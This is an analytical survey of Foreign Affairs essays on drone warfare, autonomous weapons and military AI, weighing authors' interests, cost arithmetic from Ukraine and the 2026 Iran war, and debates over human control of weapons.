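# Foreign Affairs essays on military AI, autonomous weapons and drone warfare

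## The magazine, its authors and the terms they use

*Foreign Affairs* is an American magazine about international relations. The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), a membership organization and think tank founded in 1921, prints it six times a year and publishes more essays on the magazine's website between issues. Most contributors are scholars, executives, and current or former officials, and most argue for what a government, usually that of the United States, should do. Since 2013 the magazine has published a run of essays on drones, on weapons that find their own targets, and on artificial intelligence in military and nuclear decisions. Several authors helped write the policies they discuss or have invested in the weapons.

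Foreign Affairs has a small readership for an American magazine. The Council on Foreign Relations' *2026 Annual Report* (2026) gives a circulation of 222,000, up from 218,000 in the Council's *Annual Report 2025* (2025). AAM's *Magazine Media Intelligence Preview* (2026), a table from the industry's auditing body, lists The Atlantic at about 1.46 million, Wired at 522,000 and Harper's at 104,000. Foreign Affairs does not appear in that table, so its figure comes only from its publisher, the Council.

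The magazine offers its authors readers in government, the military and universities. The Council on Foreign Relations, which publishes it, had 5,397 members in mid-2025, including 422 in government and 126 in the military. Sales of group subscriptions to universities and government bodies have been growing by more than 10 percent a year. Direct evidence of the magazine's influence is older and comes from the Council's own advertising. In the mid-2000s, the Council reported that a biennial survey of American opinion leaders had ranked the magazine fifth for influence in 2002–03 and first in 2004–05.

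In their guidelines for authors, the editors of Foreign Affairs ask for prose that professionals and general readers can both enjoy. They say that they try to avoid footnotes and "do not have fact checkers." Authors should be able to supply a citation for any fact, but readers don't see it. In a long essay on American military technology, Paul Scharre (2026) credits one historical statistic to the political scientist Stephen Biddle and another number to the research group Epoch AI, but he gives no source for most of his numbers. He puts the price of an Iranian Shahed drone at $35,000 or, on "some recent estimates," $7,000, a fivefold difference, without saying whose estimates they are.

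The magazine also prints some simple factual errors. Schmidt (2025) writes in *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* that the Russian airbases Ukraine struck in June 2025 were 5,000 miles from Kyiv. Belaya, the farthest base the drones hit, is about 3,000 miles (roughly 5,000 kilometers) from Kyiv. The error doesn't affect the essay's argument, but it is a reason to treat an unsourced number in the magazine as only the author's claim until another source confirms it.

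### The essays

In 2013 drones were still mainly an American weapon for killing suspected terrorists. Daniel Byman defended the strikes in that year's July/August issue, and Audrey Kurth Cronin argued against relying on them. By 2019 concern had shifted to China and Russia. In *The New Revolution in Military Affairs*, Brose (2019) urged the Pentagon to stop concentrating its money on a few large ships and aircraft and to build big networks of cheap systems instead.

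After Russia invaded Ukraine, Foreign Affairs authors could draw on the war in their arguments. Scharre discussed how to control autonomous weapons in *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare*. Mark Milley, a retired general, and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, called for an overhaul of the US military. Michael Horowitz coined the phrase "precise mass" for accurate weapons that are cheap enough to field in very large numbers. Biddle, however, saw more continuity than revolution in the fighting in Ukraine. *America's Drone Delusion*, by the British air power specialist Justin Bronk, attributed the drone's success there partly to the conditions of a stalemate.

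A smaller group of essays covers AI and nuclear weapons. Henry Kissinger and Graham Allison wrote about arms control in 2023, and Sam Winter-Levy and Nikita Lalwani wrote about deterrence in 2025.

Foreign Affairs published essays on these subjects more often in 2026, the year of the American war with Iran. *The Illusion of Readiness* (2026), by Brown and Kaplan, appeared in February. An essay by David Petraeus and Isaac Flanagan, which the digest site ThinkTankWeekly lists as *The Autonomous Battlefield* (2026), followed in March. The July/August issue, *Who Will Win The Next War?* (2026), opened with Scharre's essay and included one by Rose Gottemoeller on nuclear deterrence. Doug Beck's essay appeared in the September/October issue, *The End of The Alliance* (2026).

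| Date | Author | Essay | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Jul/Aug 2013 | Byman | *Why Drones Work* | US drone strikes do better than the alternatives |
| Jul/Aug 2013 | Cronin | *Why Drones Fail* | Drone strikes serve tactics and hurt strategy |
| May/Jun 2019 | Brose | *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* | Many cheap networked systems should replace a few large ones |
| Aug 2023 | Biddle | *Back in the Trenches* | New technology has not revolutionized the war in Ukraine |
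| Oct 2023 | Kissinger and Allison | *The Path to AI Arms Control* | Washington and Beijing should talk about limits on AI |
| Feb 2024 | Scharre | *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* | How to limit the dangers of autonomous weapons |
| Aug 2024 | Milley and Schmidt | *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future* | Drones and AI have changed war faster than the US military has |
| Nov/Dec 2024 | Horowitz | *Battles of Precise Mass* | Accurate weapons are now cheap enough to use in bulk |
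| Aug 2025 | Winter-Levy and Lalwani | *The End of Mutual Assured Destruction?* | Whether AI could rob a nuclear power of its ability to retaliate |
| Aug 2025 | Schmidt and Greg Grant | *The Dawn of Automated Warfare* | Drones decide battles in Ukraine, and automation comes next |
| Feb 2026 | Brown and Kaplan | *The Illusion of Readiness* | What Ukraine's use of commercial technology means for the US |
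| Mar 2026 | Petraeus and Flanagan | *The Autonomous Battlefield* | Autonomy is a problem of command more than of drone numbers |
| Jul/Aug 2026 | Scharre | *Losing the War of the Future* | Drones and AI are eroding America's military lead |
| Jul/Aug 2026 | Gottemoeller | *The Strange Defeat of Nuclear Deterrence* | A coming crisis in nuclear stability |
| Sep/Oct 2026 | Beck | *America's Missing Military Revolution* | Washington may still lose the technology race |

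### Who writes them

Scharre led the Pentagon working group that drafted Directive 3000.09, the department's first policy on autonomy in weapons, in 2012. He now works at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank. Horowitz, a political scientist at the University of Pennsylvania, directed the Pentagon's Emerging Capabilities Policy Office and then served as deputy assistant secretary of defense for force development and emerging capabilities before publishing the precise-mass essay. Beck ran the Defense Innovation Unit, which buys commercial technology for the Pentagon.

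Other authors have a commercial stake. The magazine's author note identifies Brose as a former staff director of the Senate Armed Services Committee who had become head of strategy at Anduril, which makes autonomous military systems. Petraeus commanded American forces in Iraq and Afghanistan, ran the CIA, and joined the private investment firm KKR in 2013. Schmidt has the most direct stake. A parenthesis in the 2025 essay states that Schmidt has long invested in defense technology and "is currently an investor in companies supplying drones to Ukraine." The disclosure is in the body of the text, where readers will see it, but Schmidt doesn't name the companies or give the size of the holdings.

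Ties like these give authors knowledge that an outsider would struggle to get. Schmidt and Grant had been traveling to Ukraine since September 2022, and their account of how FPV drones took over the front starts from a conversation with the commander of a brigade's drone unit. Scharre and Horowitz have taken a weapons policy through the Pentagon themselves, so they know how the process works.

Readers can't easily separate what an author with a stake in the subject has seen from what that author needs to be true. Schmidt and Grant write that Ukrainian drones cause 80 percent of Russian casualties and account for 90 percent of destroyed Russian tanks and armored vehicles. They give no source alongside these figures, and higher figures make a better case for buying drones. The figures may still be right, and Schmidt may have invested because the evidence was already convincing, but someone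 without a stake should check them.

Former officials more often have their reputation at stake than money. On the CFR podcast *The New Weapons of War, With Michael Horowitz*, Horowitz told Lindsay he was "very confident" that the United States would always keep a human responsible for the use of force. His judgment is informed, but he had helped run the policy. Former officials don't always defend their old department. Scharre bluntly criticizes Replicator, a 2023 Pentagon program that aimed to produce thousands of cheap autonomous systems and, by Scharre's count, yielded only hundreds.

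The publisher has interests too. James Taiclet, the head of the arms maker Lockheed Martin, sits on the Council's board, and companies that pay $50,000 or more a year for corporate membership get free or discounted advertising in the magazine. The Council calls Foreign Affairs "editorially independent," and the magazine's essays on this subject give that claim some support. Scharre, for example, attacks the Pentagon's long habit of buying ever more expensive weapons in small numbers, and such weapons are a large part of Lockheed's business. A narrow outlook seems a more likely problem than commercial influence. Horowitz is a senior fellow at the Council. Grant and Scharre have both worked at CNAS, whose co-founder, Michèle Flournoy, is on the Council's board. Nearly all the authors in the table are Americans asking how Washington should prepare, so they could all make the same mistake.

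### The terms

A *remotely piloted drone* is an uncrewed vehicle that a person steers over a communications link. One example is the first-person-view (FPV) drone, the small quadcopter that both armies fly in Ukraine. The pilot watches live video from its camera and flies it into a tank or a trench.

A *one-way attack drone* carries explosives and destroys itself on its target. Most FPV drones fit that description, but writers usually reserve the term for longer-range machines such as the Iranian-designed Shahed-136. The basic Shahed flies without a pilot to coordinates that its crew enters before launch.

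*Electronic jamming* means blocking a radio signal with noise. If Russian troops jam the link to an FPV drone, the pilot's picture breaks up and the drone is lost, often just short of the target. Many Ukrainian drones therefore have *terminal guidance*, software that takes over when the link fails and, according to Scharre, can fly the drone the last several hundred meters without the pilot. Jamming can also block GPS, so some Ukrainian long-range drones navigate by comparing camera images with stored satellite images.

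An *autonomous weapon* selects and attacks targets without further human action once someone has activated it. The basic Shahed doesn't qualify, because a person tells it where to go. Nor does a drone with terminal guidance, because its pilot picks the target before the drone finishes the attack. The Saker Scout would qualify, based on a 2023 claim by its Ukrainian maker, Saker, that the drone had found and attacked targets on its own on a small scale.

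A weapon has a human *in the loop* if a person must approve each attack, as the crew of an American Predator drone did before firing a missile. It has a human *on the loop* if it can attack unless a person stops it. In its automatic mode, for example, the Patriot air defense system can fire at an incoming missile while its operators watch, ready to intervene.

Officials use "in the loop" more loosely than this, which causes a good deal of confusion, because two people can agree that humans must stay in the loop and still disagree about nearly every weapon. Horowitz explained to Lindsay that when senior American leaders promise a human in the loop, they mean that some person will be responsible for the decision to use force. They do not mean that anyone will supervise the weapon as it strikes, just as no soldier supervises a bullet. A commander who launches an autonomous weapon into an area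 and answers for the result is therefore "in the loop" in the looser sense but not in the stricter one, because nobody approved the particular target.

Even the definition of "autonomous weapon" remains unsettled. In October 2026 Horowitz and Lauren Kahn, a researcher at Georgetown University, argued in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The Autonomous Weapons Debate (Still) Has a Definition Problem* that lawmakers should ask how autonomous a weapon is, not whether it is autonomous. Their argument has some merit, since the distance covered by terminal guidance could grow in small steps from hundreds of meters to many miles, but a legal rule still has to draw a line somewhere.

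### What counts as influence

An essay can have influence because people adopt its term or cite its argument, or because a government carries out its proposal. Each can happen without the others. An officer can talk about "precise mass" without having read Horowitz's essay, and a critic can cite the essay to attack it.

Anyone can date when others used an essay's terms or cited it. Taiwan's defense ministry printed a Chinese translation of Brose's essay in its journal in September 2019, a few months after the original, so the ministry thought its officers should read the argument. The translation doesn't show whether the essay changed which weapons Taiwan bought. Authors' fame also inflates this kind of evidence. When Milley and Schmidt published their essay in August 2024, the columnist Bay (2024) wrote in *Milley and Schmidt Consider Wars of the Future* that their main theme wasn't new,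 but that their names would make the media notice.

Influence on policy is much harder to establish, because a policy that follows an essay may have other causes. Brose called for large numbers of cheap systems in 2019 and the Pentagon announced Replicator in 2023, but Russia invaded Ukraine in between, and a Pentagon official who had never read Foreign Affairs could have drawn the same lesson from the news. Replicator began more than a year before Horowitz's essay on precise mass, while Horowitz was working in the Pentagon, so the essay gave a name to something the government was already trying to do.

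The most recent essays could also be mistakenly credited with policies that follow them. Scharre called in June 2026 for many more low-cost drones, but by Scharre's own account the Pentagon had already committed over $1 billion to produce 340,000 of them by 2027. If those drones arrive on time, the essay will not be the reason, even though it was published first. Authors who recently left government may also know what their former colleagues are planning, so a proposal that seems to have caused a policy may be closer to a forecast of it.

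Better evidence that an essay shaped policy would be an official document that cites it, testimony from someone involved in the decision, or an unusual detail in the policy that appeared first in the magazine. The Council's own measures are weaker. It counted more than 20,000 media mentions of the magazine in its 2025 fiscal year, which shows attention but not influence. A year later it reported that an essay on Germany's growing power had led to a meeting between its author, Liana Fix, and the German chancellor, Friedrich Merz. The meeting shows that Fix had access to Merz, but he may not have changed any policy because of it.

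## Precise mass and the drone war in Ukraine

In his late 2024 essay, Horowitz argues that guidance is now so cheap that a military no longer has to choose between mass and precision. It can have precise mass, meaning very large numbers of cheap and accurate weapons. Commanders used to want mass, or more soldiers, guns and aircraft than the enemy had, partly because their weapons usually missed. Less than 20 percent of bombs in World War II fell within 1,000 feet of their targets (Horowitz and Schwartz 2024, *Stealth and Scale*). From the 1970s the United States instead bought guided weapons that rarely missed and let its forces shrink, until the navy and the air force were about a third of their 1965 size.

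Unlike a drone swarm, precise mass does not require the weapons to coordinate their movements. A thousand pilots who each fly one FPV drone would count, and so would a thousand Shaheds flying to preset coordinates. The weapons need not be autonomous, or even drones. Horowitz includes cruise missiles that could cost as little as $150,000.

The argument for precise mass rests on cheap weapons that use cameras, satellite navigation and autopilots from commercial industry. With these, Iran and the Houthis in Yemen can make the kind of strike that once only the most advanced militaries could. Commanders can also afford to lose most of these weapons. Horowitz thinks that, for now, defenders spend more to stop them than attackers spend to send them. He also thinks a war of several years favors the side with deep stocks, because expensive missiles run out early and take years to replace. He concludes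 that the United States should buy cheap weapons in bulk alongside a smaller number of its most capable ones, and he doesn't expect tanks or artillery to disappear.

The argument depends heavily on the claim about losses, as Horowitz's earlier work shows. In *Separating Fact from Fiction in the Debate over Drone Proliferation* (2016), Horowitz, Kreps and Fuhrmann predicted that drones would rarely be "winning weapons" between states because air defenses could shoot them down. Most armed drones at the time were large, reusable aircraft that cost millions of dollars. Defenders also shoot down most Shaheds, but the attacker can afford to lose them.

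### The cost arithmetic

An attacker's cost per hit is the price of the weapon divided by the share of shots that hit. Schmidt and Grant put the price of a Ukrainian FPV drone at just under $800 and an average unit's success rate at no more than ten percent, so each hit costs about $8,000. A new tank costs more than $10 million, while the drones used to destroy one would cost about $80,000 even if it took ten hits.

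The attack drones are only part of the expense. The brigade drone unit that Schmidt and Grant visited has over 1,000 troops and spends about $2.5 million a month on surveillance drones. If it also flew 5,000 FPV drones a month, as brigades on the busiest fronts do, and a tenth of them hit, surveillance would add $5,000 to the cost of each hit, not counting wages. The low success rate also limits what "precise" means here, since an FPV drone can strike a chosen hatch or doorway only if it arrives, and most don't.

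The same calculation applies to long-range strikes. Ukraine intercepts about 80 percent of Shaheds, according to Horowitz and Kahn in *Iran's Drone Advantage* (2026). At $35,000 apiece, Russia pays about $175,000 for each one that gets through. The American air-launched cruise missile that Horowitz uses for comparison costs between $1 million and $2 million. The missile is also harder to shoot down and carries a much heavier warhead, so comparing prices alone overstates the Shahed's advantage.

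Analysts usually calculate the defender's cost-exchange ratio, which is the cost of stopping an attack divided by the cost of launching it. When Iran fired more than 300 drones and missiles at Israel in April 2024, the attack reportedly cost $80 million to launch and $1 billion to stop, a ratio of 12.5. But the Iranian weapons cost about $250,000 each on average, several times the price of a Shahed. Much of the money must have gone on missiles, so 12.5 is a poor estimate of the ratio for drones alone.

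Scharre gives prices for three American interceptors and two for the Shahed. The ratios below assume that one interceptor always brings down one drone.

| Interceptor | Price | Ratio if a Shahed costs $35,000 | Ratio if a Shahed costs $7,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Patriot | $4 million | 114 | 571 |
| Coyote | $125,000 | 3.6 | 18 |
| Merops | $15,000 | 0.4 | 2.1 |

The choice of interceptor affects the cost comparison more than any other factor. Replacing a Patriot with a Merops cuts the ratio of interceptor cost to drone cost by a factor of more than 250. A Merops costs less than a Shahed at the higher Shahed price, but twice as much at the lower one. A defender who needs three Merops interceptors to stop one $35,000 drone also spends more than the drone costs.

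These ratios leave out the value of what the defender is protecting. According to a Hoover Institution essay, cheap Iranian drones damaged a $1.1 billion early-warning radar in Qatar. On money alone, a $4 million Patriot would have been worth firing at any drone with at least a 1-in-250 chance of destroying that radar. Scharre calls shooting down a Shahed with a Patriot a Pyrrhic victory, but that depends on whether the drone is heading for an empty field or a target like the radar.

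A rich defender may run out of interceptors before it runs out of money, because more spending cannot quickly increase production. Horowitz and Kahn write in *First Ukraine, Now Iran* that Lockheed Martin made about 600 Patriot interceptors in 2025. By March 2, the third day of the 2026 war with Iran, the United Arab Emirates alone reported that Iran had aimed 871 missiles and drones at it.

Horowitz claimed only that defense costs more "at present," and cheaper defenses may justify that caution. Lasers and other directed-energy weapons could sharply reduce the cost of each shot. Scanlon (2026), in *Pentagon names 4 directed-energy weapons for counter-drone program at US bases*, reports that the military will field and test four of them at home. But Horowitz concedes that people have been predicting useful laser weapons for about forty years, so it would be rash to plan on them yet.

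### How much drones have changed the war

Schmidt and Grant's figure of 80 percent of Russian casualties is at the top of the range. Horowitz, in *Ukraine's Operation Spider's Web Shows Future of Drone Warfare*, says "up to" 80 percent along the front lines, and Bronk (2025), in *America's Drone Delusion*, says up to 70 percent in some parts of the front. Both are maximums, whereas Schmidt and Grant give theirs as the overall share.

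Official Ukrainian counts allow a rough check of the 80 percent share. ArmyInform's *Russian Losses From Ukrainian Drone Strikes Exceed 300,000 personnel this year* (2026) gives 302,000 Russian casualties from drones between January and late October. UNITED24 Media's *Russia's Troop Losses Hit Record 68,104 in November* reports the General Staff's total for all Russian losses that month, the highest monthly figure so far. If every earlier month was lower, Russia lost at most about 681,000 people in the first ten months of the year, and drones caused at least 44 percent of those losses. That minimum is consistent with a share of 80 percent, but also with 50 percent, and Kyiv supplied both counts.

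The claim that drones destroy 90 percent of Russian armor raises a different problem, because several weapons often contribute to one kill. Whoever compiles the statistics has to credit one of them, and a drone is usually involved. Schmidt and Grant describe Ukrainian bomber drones dropping mines on roads while FPV drones herd vehicles toward the mines. One brigade attributes half of its recent vehicle kills to mines laid this way. The two also describe artillery pinning down Russian infantry so that bomber drones can attack safely.

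Weather still limits what drones can do, so an army that depends on them has to expect its enemy to wait for bad weather. Militarnyi's *20,000 in November and More Than 50,000 in Autumn 2026* (2026) reports that Ukraine's separate drone branch, the Unmanned Systems Forces, claimed to have hit more than 20,000 Russian soldiers in November 2026. But Vivdych (2026) reports in *Ukraine's drone forces beat their daily record for Russian troops hit* that the branch's daily count fell from 688 to 437 when Russia attacked under fog on November 13.

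Biddle (2023), in *Back in the Trenches*, argued that none of this amounts to a revolution. Biddle compared the damage the new weapons were doing with the damage done in earlier wars. In Military Times' *Why new tech hasn't revolutionized warfare in Ukraine* (2023), a shorter version of the essay, Biddle noted that Russia and Ukraine had each lost more than half their original tanks in a year and a half. Germany lost 113 percent of its starting stock in 1943 alone, and few people then thought the tank was finished. Ukrainian artillery, with drones to find its targets, was causing about eight Russian casualties per hundred rounds, compared with about three in World War II and two in World War I, so the rise had been slow and steady. Biddle's explanation is that armies adapt by jamming signals, spreading out, digging in and hiding.

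Biddle wrote before FPV drones had spread along the whole front, when artillery was causing most of the casualties, but his method still works. By Scharre's figure, Ukraine makes about four million drones a year, or some 3.3 million in ten months. Dividing the 302,000 casualties by that number gives about nine per hundred drones, close to where Biddle's trend line for artillery would be in 2026. The comparison is rough, since many drones only watch, some attack vehicles, and others are never used, but it suggests that a drone is about as deadly as a shell. Ukraine has far more drones than it had shells; it fired about 1.65 million shells in the first year of the war. That is good evidence for Horowitz's claim about mass, and it doesn't contradict Biddle's claim about lethality.

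Much of Schmidt and Grant's own reporting also supports Biddle's argument about adaptation. Russia has mostly given up on tank assaults and sends teams of two or three people, sometimes on motorcycles. After jamming made radio-controlled drones unreliable, Russia fielded drones that unspool up to 25 miles of fiber-optic cable behind them. Nobody can jam these drones or trace their pilots by radio, but they are slow and can fly only as far as their cable reaches. When Ukraine began using FPV drones to hunt Russian surveillance drones, the Russians flew the surveillance drones higher and fitted them with rear-facing cameras.

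Biddle's other main argument has held up less well. He argued that new weapons had not frozen the front, citing fast advances such as Ukraine's recapture of 2,300 square miles around Kharkiv in September 2022. Neither side has managed a large armored offensive since mid-2023. Bronk blames the heavy losses of tanks and elite troops early in the war. Schmidt and Grant blame surveillance drones, which spot any force that gathers for an attack. Both probably contribute, but separating their effects would take a war between armies that had not suffered such losses.

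Bronk also doubts that drones have decided the battles of the past few years. Russian aircraft drop hundreds of glide bombs a week, some weighing three tons, from more than 40 miles behind the front. The bombs can demolish bunkers that a small drone could barely damage, and Bronk thinks they did more than drones to drive Ukraine out of positions such as the hilltop city of Chasiv Yar. The two weapons probably complement each other, because drones make it deadly to move and so keep soldiers in bunkers, where the bombs can reach them.

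Schmidt and Grant predict that the side that consistently builds the most drones will probably win. They report that Russia increased its Shahed production from 300 a month to 5,000 in about a year, while Ukraine planned to double its total drone output to over four million. Bronk observes that millions of drones have not enabled either country to defeat the other.

### The war with Iran

The American war with Iran tested the argument about stocks. Scharre writes in *Losing the War of the Future* that Iran launched more than 2,200 missiles and 4,400 drones at countries in the region between February 28 and April 8, 2026. American forces fired about half of their Patriots and at least half, perhaps as much as 80 percent, of their interceptors for THAAD, a ballistic missile defense system. Ukrainian President Volodymyr Zelensky said that three days of the war had used up more Patriots than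 Ukraine had used since 2022.

This supports Horowitz's warning about relying on a small number of expensive missiles, but cheap drones were only part of the cause of the interceptor shortage. Shaheds cannot have depleted THAAD's interceptors, since THAAD isn't built to shoot at them. Scharre also attributes the worst aircraft losses, a $300 million E-3 radar plane and five damaged tankers, to Iranian missiles rather than drones. Drones did their worst damage to people and radars. One drone attack killed six of the seven American service members who died in the Iranian attacks.

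Scharre writes that the United States, Israel and the Gulf states shot down 1,700 Iranian ballistic missiles and drones, about a quarter of the number launched. But Horowitz and Kahn, writing in the war's second week, say that defenders had stopped most of the drones. In *Iran and the new arithmetic of war*, Zakaria writes that the Emirates alone detected 1,422 drones and 246 missiles in eight days. Scharre's figure of 1,700 therefore looks like an early or partial count, and is unsuitable for calculating an interception rate.

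Horowitz and Kahn consider LUCAS, a one-way attack drone that the United States copied from the Shahed, the most telling weapon of the war. It went from concept to readiness in about 18 months and first saw combat on February 28. They calculate that the $800 million the Pentagon spent on some 400 Tomahawks would have bought 23,000 LUCAS drones. They write that the Tomahawks were used to intercept Iranian drones, which must be a mistake, because a Tomahawk is a cruise missile for striking ships and targets on land. The comparison makes sense only as one between two ways to attack Iran, and they don't say which targets a small, slow drone could have destroyed.

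### Would precise mass work against China?

Bronk's main objection concerns the Pacific. A war over Taiwan would be fought mostly by aircraft and ships across thousands of miles, and the fiber-optic drones in common use in Ukraine reach about 15 miles. Small drones also can't stop ballistic missiles or intercept fast jets. Bronk expects that drones able to cover the distance and survive would cost hundreds of thousands of dollars each, and the uncrewed jets meant to fly beside American fighters may cost $20 million to $30 million each, which makes both too expensive to lose by the thousand. Foreign Affairs had already published a similar objection from the defense analyst Stacie Pettyjohn in March 2025.

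LUCAS weakens the point about price, because it costs about $35,000 and the Shahed it copies has an estimated range of 940 to 1,240 miles. But Guam is about 1,700 miles from Taiwan, and Chinese air defenses are much stronger than Iran's. Horowitz and Kahn want the Pentagon to concentrate on the longest-range versions, in effect accepting that the present ones don't reach far enough.

An attacker can avoid the problem of distance by launching drones from near the target. In June 2025 Ukraine smuggled 117 small drones into Russia on trucks and attacked bombers at bases as far as 3,000 miles from Kyiv. It claimed to have hit 41 aircraft, though Russia disputed the damage. Israel used smuggled drones against Iranian air defenses later that month. Kahn, Horowitz and Schwartz (2025), in *What Drones Can—and Cannot—Do on the Battlefield*, took the two operations as proof that expensive weapons are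 vulnerable however deep inside a country they are. Poznansky and Sand (2025), in *Spectacular Drone Strikes and the Future Sanctuary of the U.S. Homeland*, replied that Ukraine had prepared for a year and a half and Israel for several years, with some of the best intelligence services in the world. The tactic is also hard to repeat once the target country starts searching trucks. Poznansky and Sand's argument is stronger, because few militant groups could manage such an operation even though the drones themselves are cheap.

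Israel's campaign also provided evidence for the other side. In an August 2025 Foreign Affairs essay, David Deptula, a retired U.S. Air Force general, pointed out that Israeli crews flew about 1,500 combat sorties in 12 days without losing a crewed aircraft. Small drones had first knocked out some of the missiles that might have shot them down.

Bronk's most interesting evidence that cheap drones would not win a Pacific war is what China buys. China has the world's largest drone industry and is well placed to judge what drones can do, yet it is putting its money into crewed aircraft, warships and missiles. Bronk expects it to have about 1,000 J-20 stealth fighters by 2030, and it already has around 60 modern radar planes to America's 16 aging ones. But this evidence is weaker than it first appears, because stealth fighters take years to build, while a country that can produce drones on short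 notice has less reason to stockpile them in peacetime.

The best reply to Bronk comes from AEI's *The Future of War*, which grants that stealth aircraft and advanced missiles would dominate the opening of a war with China but asks how soon both sides would run out of them. The war with Iran suggests that American interceptors would run out within weeks. Bronk would agree that stocks are too small, but he wants Washington to buy more of the same missiles, and there is no cheap substitute for them against Chinese ballistic missiles.

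The two sides are closer on many of the facts than their titles suggest. Bronk thinks Taiwan could use hundreds of thousands of small drones against a landing force, and Bronk and Watling (2024) examined how armies could use drones for precision strikes "en masse" some months before Horowitz's essay appeared. Horowitz told Lindsay that he doesn't love the word "revolutionary." CNAS's *Evolution Not Revolution* (2024) concluded that drones had transformed the battlefield in Ukraine in an evolutionary way, which Horowitz and Biddle could probably both accept.

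Horowitz and Kahn disagree with Bronk mainly about money. They put American spending on precise mass at less than 0.5 percent of the defense budget, and doubling that share would hardly threaten the air force. But *Pentagon needs $50B for mass drone production, Hegseth says* (Oliverio, 2026) reports that in October 2026 the defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, sought $50 billion to expand production of autonomous systems. That would buy about 160 F-47s, the next American fighter, at Bronk's price of $300 million each, so his warning about neglecting aircraft deserves a serious answer.

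### Replicator and the spread of the phrase

Horowitz calls Replicator the Pentagon's most prominent investment in precise mass and repeats the assurance of Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy defense secretary, that the program was on track to deliver thousands of systems by August 2025. Scharre puts the number at only hundreds without giving a source, but a shortfall would have surprised few outsiders. Within months of the program's announcement, a writer in The Diplomat (2023) doubted that the Pentagon could expand production in under two years. In January 2025, Robertson (2025) reported doubts about whether the effort would last in *The Pentagon's 'Replicator' drone bonanza faces an uncertain future*.

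The failure raises doubts about the theory as well as the program. If almost anyone can now make precise weapons in bulk, the richest country in the world should have been able to make a few thousand. Scharre's explanation is that small drones use parts from a hobby market that the Chinese company DJI dominates, and that the Pentagon buys much more expensive American models to avoid depending on China. American arms makers also have little experience building anything cheaply. Ukraine succeeded with Chinese components and under the pressure of an invasion. Precise mass may be much harder to achieve for a country preparing to fight China than for one that can buy Chinese parts.

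Horowitz's phrase "precise mass" has been more successful than the Replicator program. It came too late to inspire Replicator, but other writers soon adopted it. The Army War College article *Drones and the Changing Character of War* cites the essay, partly to point out what it leaves unexplained. Zakaria, a columnist with a far larger audience than the magazine's, quoted Horowitz on the idea during the war with Iran and added, "That is the right phrase." The quotation matches Horowitz and Kahn's article on the Council on Foreign Relations' website, not the original essay. The Trump administration prefers its own slogan, "drone dominance."

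## Autonomous weapons: regulation and human control

Human pilots still choose the targets for nearly all drones in Ukraine, and jamming often cuts off their control. In *The Perilous Coming Age of AI Warfare* (Foreign Affairs, February 2024), Scharre argued that jamming would push armies toward weapons that need no pilot, and eventually toward wars that people cannot control. He wanted limits on such weapons but thought a complete ban would be futile. Ten years earlier, contributors to the magazine had been more hopeful about a ban.

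### The early case for a ban

In *Beware the Killer Robots* (2013), the political scientist Charli Carpenter described a debate in which both sides had more speculation than facts. Autonomous weapons had almost no record of use, so nobody could measure whether they would kill more civilians or fewer. Carpenter therefore thought the debate depended on two other questions. The first was whether governments must show that a new weapon meets humanitarian standards or critics must show that it doesn't. The second was whether it is wrong to let a machine decide to kill, even if the machine would be lawful and useful. Carpenter judged that the cautious side had the stronger case on both, citing international precedent and an opinion poll that found Americans uneasy about such weapons. This is good evidence of what people will accept, but it can't settle whether the practice is wrong.

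In *The Case Against Killer Robots*, Garcia (2014) urged Washington to lead the drafting of a ban on autonomous weapons, days before 117 countries met in Geneva for the first UN talks on the subject. Garcia argued that the technology was nearly ready and that the Pentagon planned to phase out human control by 2036. Garcia also expected the X-47B drone to be in naval service by 2019, but it never entered service. According to Just Security's *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, Israel's Harpy drone could find and destroy enemy radars by itself in the early 1990s, so a ban on all autonomous weapons would have covered a weapon already about twenty years old.

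Garcia added practical objections in Ethics & International Affairs (2015): nobody can guarantee that autonomous weapons will be more precise, a coding error could cause a weapon to mistake a child with a toy for a soldier with a gun, and less scrupulous governments and groups will eventually get hold of the technology. The last point also counts against a ban, since those governments and groups are the least likely to obey one.

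### How people could lose control

Scharre argues that a drone that needs no communications link is valuable because an enemy can jam the link or trace it to the pilot. Autonomy also speeds up combat, since machines react faster than people, so an army that keeps a person in every decision falls behind and has to automate too. In his account, people eventually only switch the machines on, while software selects targets and even plans campaigns. The Chinese military scholar Chen Hanghui calls the point at which combat becomes too fast for humans to make the decisions a "singularity," and Scharre takes the possibility seriously.

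The war in Ukraine has confirmed the claim about jamming. Petraeus and Flanagan report that Ukrainian operators routinely launch drones expecting to lose the link within minutes. But this only shows that a drone should be able to finish an attack alone. Terminal guidance lets it do so against a target its pilot chose, and a fiber-optic drone has no radio link to lose. In December 2024, a Ukrainian brigade assaulted Russian positions near Kharkiv using only uncrewed vehicles and drones. People controlled all of them, and the brigade lost none to jamming.

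Weapons that choose their own targets are still uncommon in the war in Ukraine. Petraeus and Flanagan describe thousands of drones that can find and strike targets without continuous control, among millions that are remotely controlled, but the thousands may include drones whose pilots pick the target. The best-documented case is Russia's V2U drone. Just Security cites Ukrainian intelligence for the claim that Russia deployed it in February 2025, and says that it can reportedly select and attack targets without an operator. The only evidence that Ukraine's Saker Scout can do the same is still its maker's claim. Scharre noted in 2024 that nobody had independently verified it, and Just Security's survey of autonomous weapons two years later doesn't mention the drone.

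Milley and Schmidt (2024) are less careful with such claims in *America Isn't Ready for the Wars of the Future*, where they write that an autonomous Turkish drone struck retreating fighters in Libya in 2020. The maker of the drone, the Kargu-2, disputes that it was operating autonomously, and the UN report behind the claim described only a potential autonomous attack.

Autonomy is less closely tied to speed than Scharre suggests. A drone that steers itself to a tank gets there no sooner than one with a pilot. Automation saves time mainly in staff officers' work before launch (finding targets, comparing options and passing on orders) and in defense against missiles that arrive faster than a person can aim.

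Scharre compares the pressure on militaries to match their rivals' speed to high-frequency trading, in which algorithms buy and sell faster than people can follow. But a trader who is a fraction of a second late loses the deal, whereas a slower army can dig in, spread out or jam its enemy's sensors, so it may not have to match the speed. The comparison is also too reassuring, because an exchange can halt trading when algorithms malfunction and nobody has that power over a war.

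Scharre concedes that faster machines could, in theory, give people more time to think, but expects competition to use up that time. Whether it does depends on what sets the deadline. Suppose an attack drone needs an hour to reach a city and analysts need twenty minutes to identify it. Software that identifies it in one minute gives the defenders nineteen more minutes to think, which the attacker cannot take away by using faster computers. But if the target is a missile launcher that is about to drive away, the attacking force uses the time saved to fire sooner. Scharre's pessimism therefore applies much better to hunting moving targets than to early warning.

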